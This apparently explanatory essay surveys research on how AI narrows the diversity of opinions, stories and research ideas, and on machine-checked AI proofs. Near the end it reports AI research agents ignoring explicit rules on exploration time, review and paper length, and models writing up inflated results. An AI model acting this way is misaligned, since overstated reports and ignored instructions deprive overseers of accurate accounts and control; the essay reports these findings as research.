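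The agents tended to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when agents wrote without consulting their users, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents partly express the language model's view of a topic instead of their users' views.

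The comparison is weak because only 33 opinions came from interviews about the topic, and people who do such interviews may have stronger or more unusual views. Still, it is hard to explain shared opening words by the beliefs of 36 different people. If the suspicion is right, a discussion among a thousand agents could contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions, and its apparent consensus would be poor evidence of what the public thinks.

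Users can correct their agents, and a weekly email invites them to. But of the 91 people whose agents ran on the website's own system, only eight had revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many had probably never looked. This resembles cognitive surrender, except that people who accept a chatbot's answer have at least seen it. People who don't follow the discussion also miss the chance to change their minds, which is one of the main reasons to deliberate.

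Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement and concluded that statements representing all the agents tend to be vague, while statements specific enough to act on lose support. This trade-off would be a problem for any mediator that aims at agreement, but the evidence for it depends on which AI judged the statements. Two AI judges, and no users, compared each statement with a basic summary from each agent's point of view. One judge preferred the most specific statements in 26% of clear verdicts, and the other in 87%.

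A better test would involve the users. Low and colleagues cite a standard from Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person taking part. Researchers could ask a random sample of users to rank the statements without seeing their agents' rankings, then rerun the vote with the users' rankings. If the winner often changed, the agents would not be ready to represent anyone in a real decision.

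## Short stories written with AI ideas

The HABERMOLT agents wrote similar opinions on behalf of different people. People who write for themselves may also produce similar work if they get their ideas from the same AI. This matters in creative work because a story or an invention is valuable partly because it differs from others. AI could help every writer produce a better story while reducing the variety available to readers.

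### Eight sentences about an adventure

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment with 293 people in the United Kingdom who were not selected for writing skill. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned 95 people to write alone, 100 to a group that could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and 98 to a group that could ask for up to five. Nearly nine in ten of those who could ask for ideas did so. They could not paste the ideas into their stories.

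Another 600 people then rated about six stories each on nine-point scales, before learning whether AI had been involved. The novelty score was the average of their ratings for how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score was the average of their ratings for how well the story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
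|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | +6.3% | +10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | +5.5% | +11.5% |

These gains are modest. Even with up to five AI ideas, novelty rose by only 0.3 points and usefulness by 0.45. Readers also enjoyed the AI-assisted stories more and found more plot twists in them, but did not find them funnier.

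The less creative writers in the table are those who did badly on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. With up to five AI ideas, their stories scored about as well as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas. Writers with AI did not rate their own stories any higher, so they apparently didn't notice the benefit.

### How much more alike the stories were

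To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser had a model turn each story into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by 100:

similarity = 100 × (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

They compared each story with the average of the other stories in its group. The average similarity was about 90.0 for people who wrote alone. It was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five.

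All short adventure stories score high on this scale, so an increase of less than one point is larger than it looks. The similarity scores of the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, and the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Judging from the published standard errors, one AI idea raised similarity by about half a standard deviation. A typical story written with one AI idea was therefore closer to its group's average than roughly 70% of the unassisted stories were to theirs.

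The stories became more alike, yet readers rated them as more novel. Both can be true because each reader saw only two stories on each topic, so a twist that appeared in dozens of stories would still have surprised most readers.

### A dilemma that grows with use

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a *social dilemma*, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer who uses AI gets better ratings, while all readers share the loss of variety.

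How much variety is lost depends on how many people use the AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen works. If a share *x* of writers use AI, then:

diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *M* + *x*² × *A*

*H* is the average difference between two stories written without AI, *A* the difference between two written with it, and *M* the difference between one of each. Suppose *H* and *M* are 1 and *A* is 0.6. If a tenth of writers use AI, diversity falls only from 1 to 0.996. If the share of users rises from 90% to 100%, diversity falls from 0.676 to 0.6, a drop 19 times as large. Early users can even increase diversity if their stories differ more from unassisted stories than unassisted stories differ from one another. The dilemma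 therefore becomes serious only when most people use similar AI.

Unlike in the experiment, writers would also suffer some of the harm themselves. An editor who receives the same plot fifty times will probably reject it, so writers who want to be published have a reason to write something different. But they can't easily do so, because they don't know which ideas the chatbot has given other writers.

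Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. Participants proposed creative hypotheses for puzzles such as why the stars might be disappearing one by one. The researchers offered each of three groups of 50 people a different kind of help, which participants could refuse. The table compares each group, including those who refused, with people who had no AI.

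| Help offered | Share who accepted | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | 50% | 84% | 124% | 60% |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94% | 103% | 79% |
| Ideas only | 67% | 105% | 95% | 88% |

The finished answers saved the most time and scored best, but they reduced diversity most. Ideas alone did not reduce diversity, although they did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The quality figures are less certain. When the researchers required people to use the ideas and calculated the result for the same share of users, quality was 105% instead of 95%.

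### Whether other studies agree

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who used AI produced more creative work than people who didn't, by 0.27 standard deviations, but their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86. AI working alone was about as creative as people. The loss of diversity looks much larger than the gain in creativity, but only a minority of the studies measured diversity, and many of the 28 used older models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

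*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found evidence in the other direction. It followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI or both. Diversity declined in the AI-only networks. The mixed networks started out about as diverse as the human-only ones and ended up the most diverse. AI may narrow ideas less when people keep changing its work than when they take one suggestion and stop.

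Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, studied ideas for products that college students might buy for under $50. Ideas from GPT-4 were seven times as likely as human ideas to be among the best 10%, judged by whether customers said they would buy the product, but they were also much more alike. Newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Getting better but less varied ideas is worthwhile for a company that needs one good product, because it can discard the bad and repetitive ones, but it is less worthwhile for a whole industry if every company asks the same model.

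### Whether different models have the same ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often produce similar ideas, which could limit how much variety people gain by using different models. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. On a scale where 1 means identical, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of requests. Across different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

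Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and such pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2. Two answers to the same request will score much higher even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues report across models. Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did, so some excess similarity remains.

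The models often repeat the same ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 81% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since the ancient Greeks, and neither paper shows how often they make it now. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small comparison, but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

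Experiments that gave people and AI the same task provide better evidence that AI is less varied. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-4 Turbo wrote short stories in stages. The human stories scored 0.53 for diversity and the AI stories 0.19, although readers rated the AI stories as more creative (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7). More variety doesn't necessarily give readers a better story. For example, one person added to the diversity of the human stories by ignoring the prompt about a conscious AI and writing about a young man asleep on a bench.

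### Creativity after the AI is gone

People who use AI for ideas might learn from those ideas, or they might get out of the habit of coming up with their own. Doshi and Hauser's participants each wrote only one story, so their experiment can't show which happens. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiyong Zhou and colleagues, *Creative Scar without Generative AI*, which found that people's gains in individual creativity did not last after they lost access to the AI, but their work kept becoming more alike.

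A writer whose stories improve with AI and return to their old standard without it has learned nothing, but she is no less creative than before. The lasting similarity is more worrying, because it suggests that people keep using the AI's patterns in work they think of as their own. To find out whether using AI makes people less creative, researchers would have to compare AI users with people who spent the same months writing without it, by having both groups write unaided at the end.

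### Research ideas before and after the work

Readers can judge an eight-sentence story as soon as they read it, but a research idea may sound excellent and fail when somebody tries it. In an earlier study, experts in language technology rated ideas from an AI as more novel than ideas from other experts. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes a study in which researchers carried out both kinds of ideas and reviewers scored the results. The table shows how the scores changed on a ten-point scale.

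| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.01 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | +0.08 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Overall | −0.63 | −1.98 |

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the effectiveness scores behind these changes. The AI ideas' score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference could be due to chance, so the AI ideas did not clearly turn out worse than the human ones, but they did turn out much worse than they had first looked. In six AI projects, the researchers used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned human one, but this and other changes explain only a small part of the drop.

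A research group that chose between these proposals before trying them out would therefore have favoured the AI's ideas for an advantage that disappeared in practice. Running small trials of several ideas would be a better way to choose than voting for the most exciting proposal.

Weak ideas also seem to hold back AI-generated economics papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports that they were 2.23 standard deviations below human papers in the quality of their ideas and 0.90 below in execution. This limit may not be permanent, since newer systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof.

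### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on the variety of research, and it covers much more than chatbots. It analysed 41.3 million papers, which according to Physics World date from 1980 to 2025 and come from physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine. A language model identified the papers that had used AI, and its classifications agreed fairly well with experts'.

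Zhao (2026) reports in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, received five times as many citations and became leaders sooner. But research that used AI covered a narrower range of knowledge. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes "lonely crowds", popular topics on which many scientists work with little interaction between their papers, so more of their research overlaps.

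This resembles the writers' dilemma, but the cause is probably different. "AI" here includes early machine learning, which can't suggest a research topic but works best where there is plenty of data. Scientists who use it therefore have a reason to choose the same data-rich problems, even if every idea is their own. More varied chatbots would not change that. The University of Chicago's account recommends rewarding research in areas with little data, which addresses this cause.

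The career benefits are also less certain than the ratios suggest. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may be more likely to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Scientists weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the study can't show how much of the difference AI caused.

### Ways to keep ideas varied

Doshi and Hauser sent GPT-4 the same request for every writer on a topic, so its suggestions were bound to be similar. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) repeated the experiment with AI ideas from ten invented characters. One character, Carlos from the Caribbean, loved comedy, and his plots included talking to aliens through balloon animals. Plots from different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from a request like the original.

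People then wrote 97 stories, with or without these ideas. The average similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one idea and 90.2 with up to five. The experiment was too small to show that the characters made stories more diverse, but it nearly rules out a rise in similarity as large as Doshi and Hauser's. The confidence interval for the change with one idea runs from about −1.4 to +0.4 points. The characters may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because no group received ordinary AI ideas and Wan and Kalman used a newer model. They also analyzed only diversity, and balloon animals may not improve a story as much as a conventional plot does.

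More simply, a user can ask for an answer that avoids clichés. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such rewordings of the prompt on twelve topics. With the most effective ones, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so part of the added variety may have been in the wording.

Using several models also seems to help, even though their answers overlap. Terwiesch and colleagues increased diversity by pooling ideas from different companies' models. Nguyen and colleagues combined five models with invented characters and found more diversity in most settings, though they did not measure the effect of each remedy separately. Developers could build this variation into their products. That would be more reliable than leaving it to users, who can't see how similar their results are to everyone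 else's.

People can also have the ideas themselves and let the AI do the rest. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a chain of AI models planned, wrote and twice revised each story, and a person took over one of the tasks. The diversity of the final stories was 0.36 when people made the plan, 0.28 when they wrote the first draft from an AI's plan, and 0.21 when they commented on drafts. It was highest, at 0.40, when people did the revising, but this meant they worked on each story twice, and readers gave these stories the lowest average rating for creativity.

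Li and colleagues recommend planning because they conclude that it adds variety while keeping stories as creative as the AI's. The evidence that it keeps them as creative is weak. With about 24 stories per group, the human-planned stories did not differ measurably in creativity from either the all-AI stories or the all-human stories.

Nguyen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Diversity was higher in their experiments when the AI supplied ideas and a person wrote the final text than when a person supplied ideas and the AI wrote it. Both results can hold if the last writer has the most effect on diversity. Li's human drafts lost much of their variety when an AI later revised them, while human revisers' changes survived because no AI edited the text afterwards. If so, a person's own plan is most useful when the AI will write the final version.

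Neither experiment tested the simplest precaution, which is for writers to note down their own plots before seeing the AI's and then write the stories themselves. Doshi and Hauser's design could test this by requiring half of the writers with AI to submit their own idea before requesting one from the AI. If their stories were as varied as unassisted ones and still rated higher, writers could keep most of the benefit of AI with a few minutes' extra work.

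## AI proofs that a computer can check

Even experts may overrate an AI's research idea until somebody tries it out, but a computer can check whether a mathematical proof is valid. This makes mathematics the safest field for relying on AI reasoning, at least for people who only need the right answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long, so nobody can read it all. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, two groups of specialists said they were fully confident that it was correct.

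### How a proof checker works

They could be so sure because the proof is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which the writer must spell out every step. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules of logic to check that each step follows from the axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier results. If a single step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, human or AI, or on how they found it.

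In the reliance formula, a checker brings *w*, the share of right answers a person gives up for wrong ones, close to zero. An AI can then be useful even if it is nearly always wrong. Suppose each of a model's attempts to prove a theorem has an independent 1% chance of being valid. After 500 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is valid, and the checker can identify it. A chatbot that was right 1% of the time would be useless for medical advice, because patients couldn't tell which answer to follow.

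The kernel is software too, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Several checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of them have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof.

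Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for everyday use. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks. AI now does much of this work. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the Lean version of *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reviewed it after each session.

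### What a person still has to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind. For example, a mathematician could write "there are infinitely many primes" like this:

`theorem infinitely_many_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

In words, for every natural number *n* there is a number *p* that is larger than *n* and prime. Without `n < p ∧`, the line would mean only that for every *n* there is some prime number, and the number 2 would be enough to prove it. Lean would accept that proof under the same name, because names don't affect the check. A definition can also be wrong. If the author's own definition of "prime" included every odd number, the theorem would be true but worthless. The proof might also rest on an extra, unproved assumption.

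Mathematicians checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis for all of these problems. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already defined the hypothesis, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Alpöge's statement matched that definition exactly. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This test would probably have exposed a faulty definition.

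People therefore had to read a short statement and the definitions behind it instead of 17 million lines. But this takes expertise, because someone who has never studied the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, can't tell whether its definition in Lean is right. If students let AI do their exercises and learn less as a result, fewer people will be able to make this check.

### A counterexample anyone can verify

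Some results are easy to verify without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is never zero, points that are close enough together have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points have the same output, however far apart they are.

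On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that his announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map:

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

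*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. Then *u* = −1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × 1/4 = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A reader can work out the other values by hand in a few minutes. The determinant takes longer, but Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that verify the example.

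Finding the map was much harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant of such a map could have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently a slip), and all of them must cancel. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

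Asking a chatbot would have been a poor substitute for checking the arithmetic. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, within days of the announcement, what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open.

By 21 July, Tao could also explain most of why the map works. The number 30 can be written as 2 × 15, 3 × 10 or 5 × 6. Similarly, a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split in three ways into a linear factor and a quadratic one. A map that multiplies the two factors together therefore gives the same output for three different pairs. With the right restriction on the pairs, a slightly altered pair always gives a different product, so the determinant is never zero. Surprisingly, for one choice of restriction, three freely chosen numbers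 are enough to describe every pair, as the conjecture requires. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why three numbers are enough.

### A faster way to connect a network

Suppose an engineer wants to connect 1,000 villages by cable and knows the cost of each of 20,000 possible links. The cheapest network that joins them all is a *minimum spanning tree*. She can find it by adding links from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would join villages already connected. But she has to sort the links first, so the work grows somewhat faster than the number of links. Computer scientists wanted a method that runs in *linear time*, meaning that twice as many links take about twice as long.

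By 1995 researchers had a linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem that uses random choices, according to lecture notes from the University of Illinois. The fastest known algorithm without random choices, by Bernard Chazelle, took linear time multiplied by a factor that grows extremely slowly. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In February of that year, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying he had seen no plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea.

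The engineer will hardly notice the difference, because Chazelle's extra factor is tiny for any real network. The result matters more for what it shows about an older algorithm. In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) proved that their method was as fast as any method without random choices could be, up to a constant factor, but they could not work out how fast that was. Their proof covers methods that only compare costs, the version of the problem that had stayed open. If the new algorithm is of this kind, then computer scientists have had a linear-time algorithm for 27 years without knowing that it was one.

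Khanna and his colleagues' account shows another way to rely on AI safely, which is to have experts check its work. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on a related problem, describes a similar division of labour, in which Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first algorithm and the authors replaced parts of it with simpler ones and verified the result. Expert checking is slower than Lean and can miss errors, but people who have simplified a proof usually understand it, whereas Lean checks a proof without explaining it.

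### Certain but not understood

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe several illusions. In one, scientists overestimate how deeply they understand something because an AI has given them an answer. In another, they believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test.

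Some young mathematicians have no illusions about what they don't understand. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in September and early October 2026 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). One respondent compared an AI proof to a solid bridge between two mountain peaks, which people can cross without touching the rock below: "I know the proof is correct, but I don't know why it is correct." Another came closer to Messeri and Crockett's second illusion. They had missed obvious observations that weren't among the AI's suggestions, because it is hard to keep looking for a sixth idea when you already have five to choose from.

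Missing explanations can also hold up other people's research. One respondent needed the results of an AI-generated paper for their own project but couldn't work out what its main theorem meant, and none of the paper's human authors could do much to clarify it. The project had stalled for several weeks. A Lean certificate would have settled whether the theorem was true but would not have helped the respondent use it.

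The survey also suggests that the people who might do the explaining are losing interest. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that almost 70% of respondents thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% thought they had become more likely. About three quarters felt less motivated to do research. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through departments and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Many who think of leaving will also stay. But nearly all the answers came in before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems, and the mood may have worsened since.

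In September, 25 leading mathematicians argued in an open letter that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for understanding, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. They fear that AI will show whether statements are true or false so fast that nobody develops the ideas behind the answers. But one survey respondent "just wanted to know" the answers, however they came. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future.

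People who only apply a theorem just need to be certain that it is true. Engineers can use a spanning tree algorithm without knowing why it is fast. Mathematicians lose more when they don't understand a proof, because they often need its method to solve the next problem. Yet the Jacobian example shows that people can come to understand a result soon after it appears, and AI can help with that too. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take much longer to understand, though Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation.

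The greater danger is that nobody will pay for this work. If each of OpenAI's 700 solutions took one mathematician a month to explain, the job would take about 58 years of labour. A field with thousands of researchers could manage that, but only if universities rewarded explanations as well as new theorems. Several respondents doubted that they would, and one found it hard to imagine anyone funding the work on a large scale. Most of the benefit of a good explanation goes to people other than its writer, as with public answers on Stack Overflow.

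### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and they did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues prefer this method, which they call "shadow evaluation", to sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent.

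The original authors may have been hard on approaches that differed from their own, and two papers are a small sample. But some failures didn't depend on their taste. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team, reports that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be.

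In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two models a numerically scored task: to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups nevertheless overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

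Claude Fable 5 is also the model that helped find the Jacobian counterexample. The two tasks required different abilities, and training experiments are slow and expensive, so the checker alone may not explain why the model succeeded there and failed here. But a checker makes it much easier for readers to catch false claims. They could have disproved a false claim about the determinant within minutes, whereas Epoch AI could expose the inflated write-ups only because it had measured the methods itself. Someone with only the write-ups would have had to repeat the experiments to discover the inflation.

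Formal proof can help only partly in such fields. An engineer could use Lean to prove that a bridge will stand if certain equations describe its steel, but she would still have to test the steel to find out whether they do.
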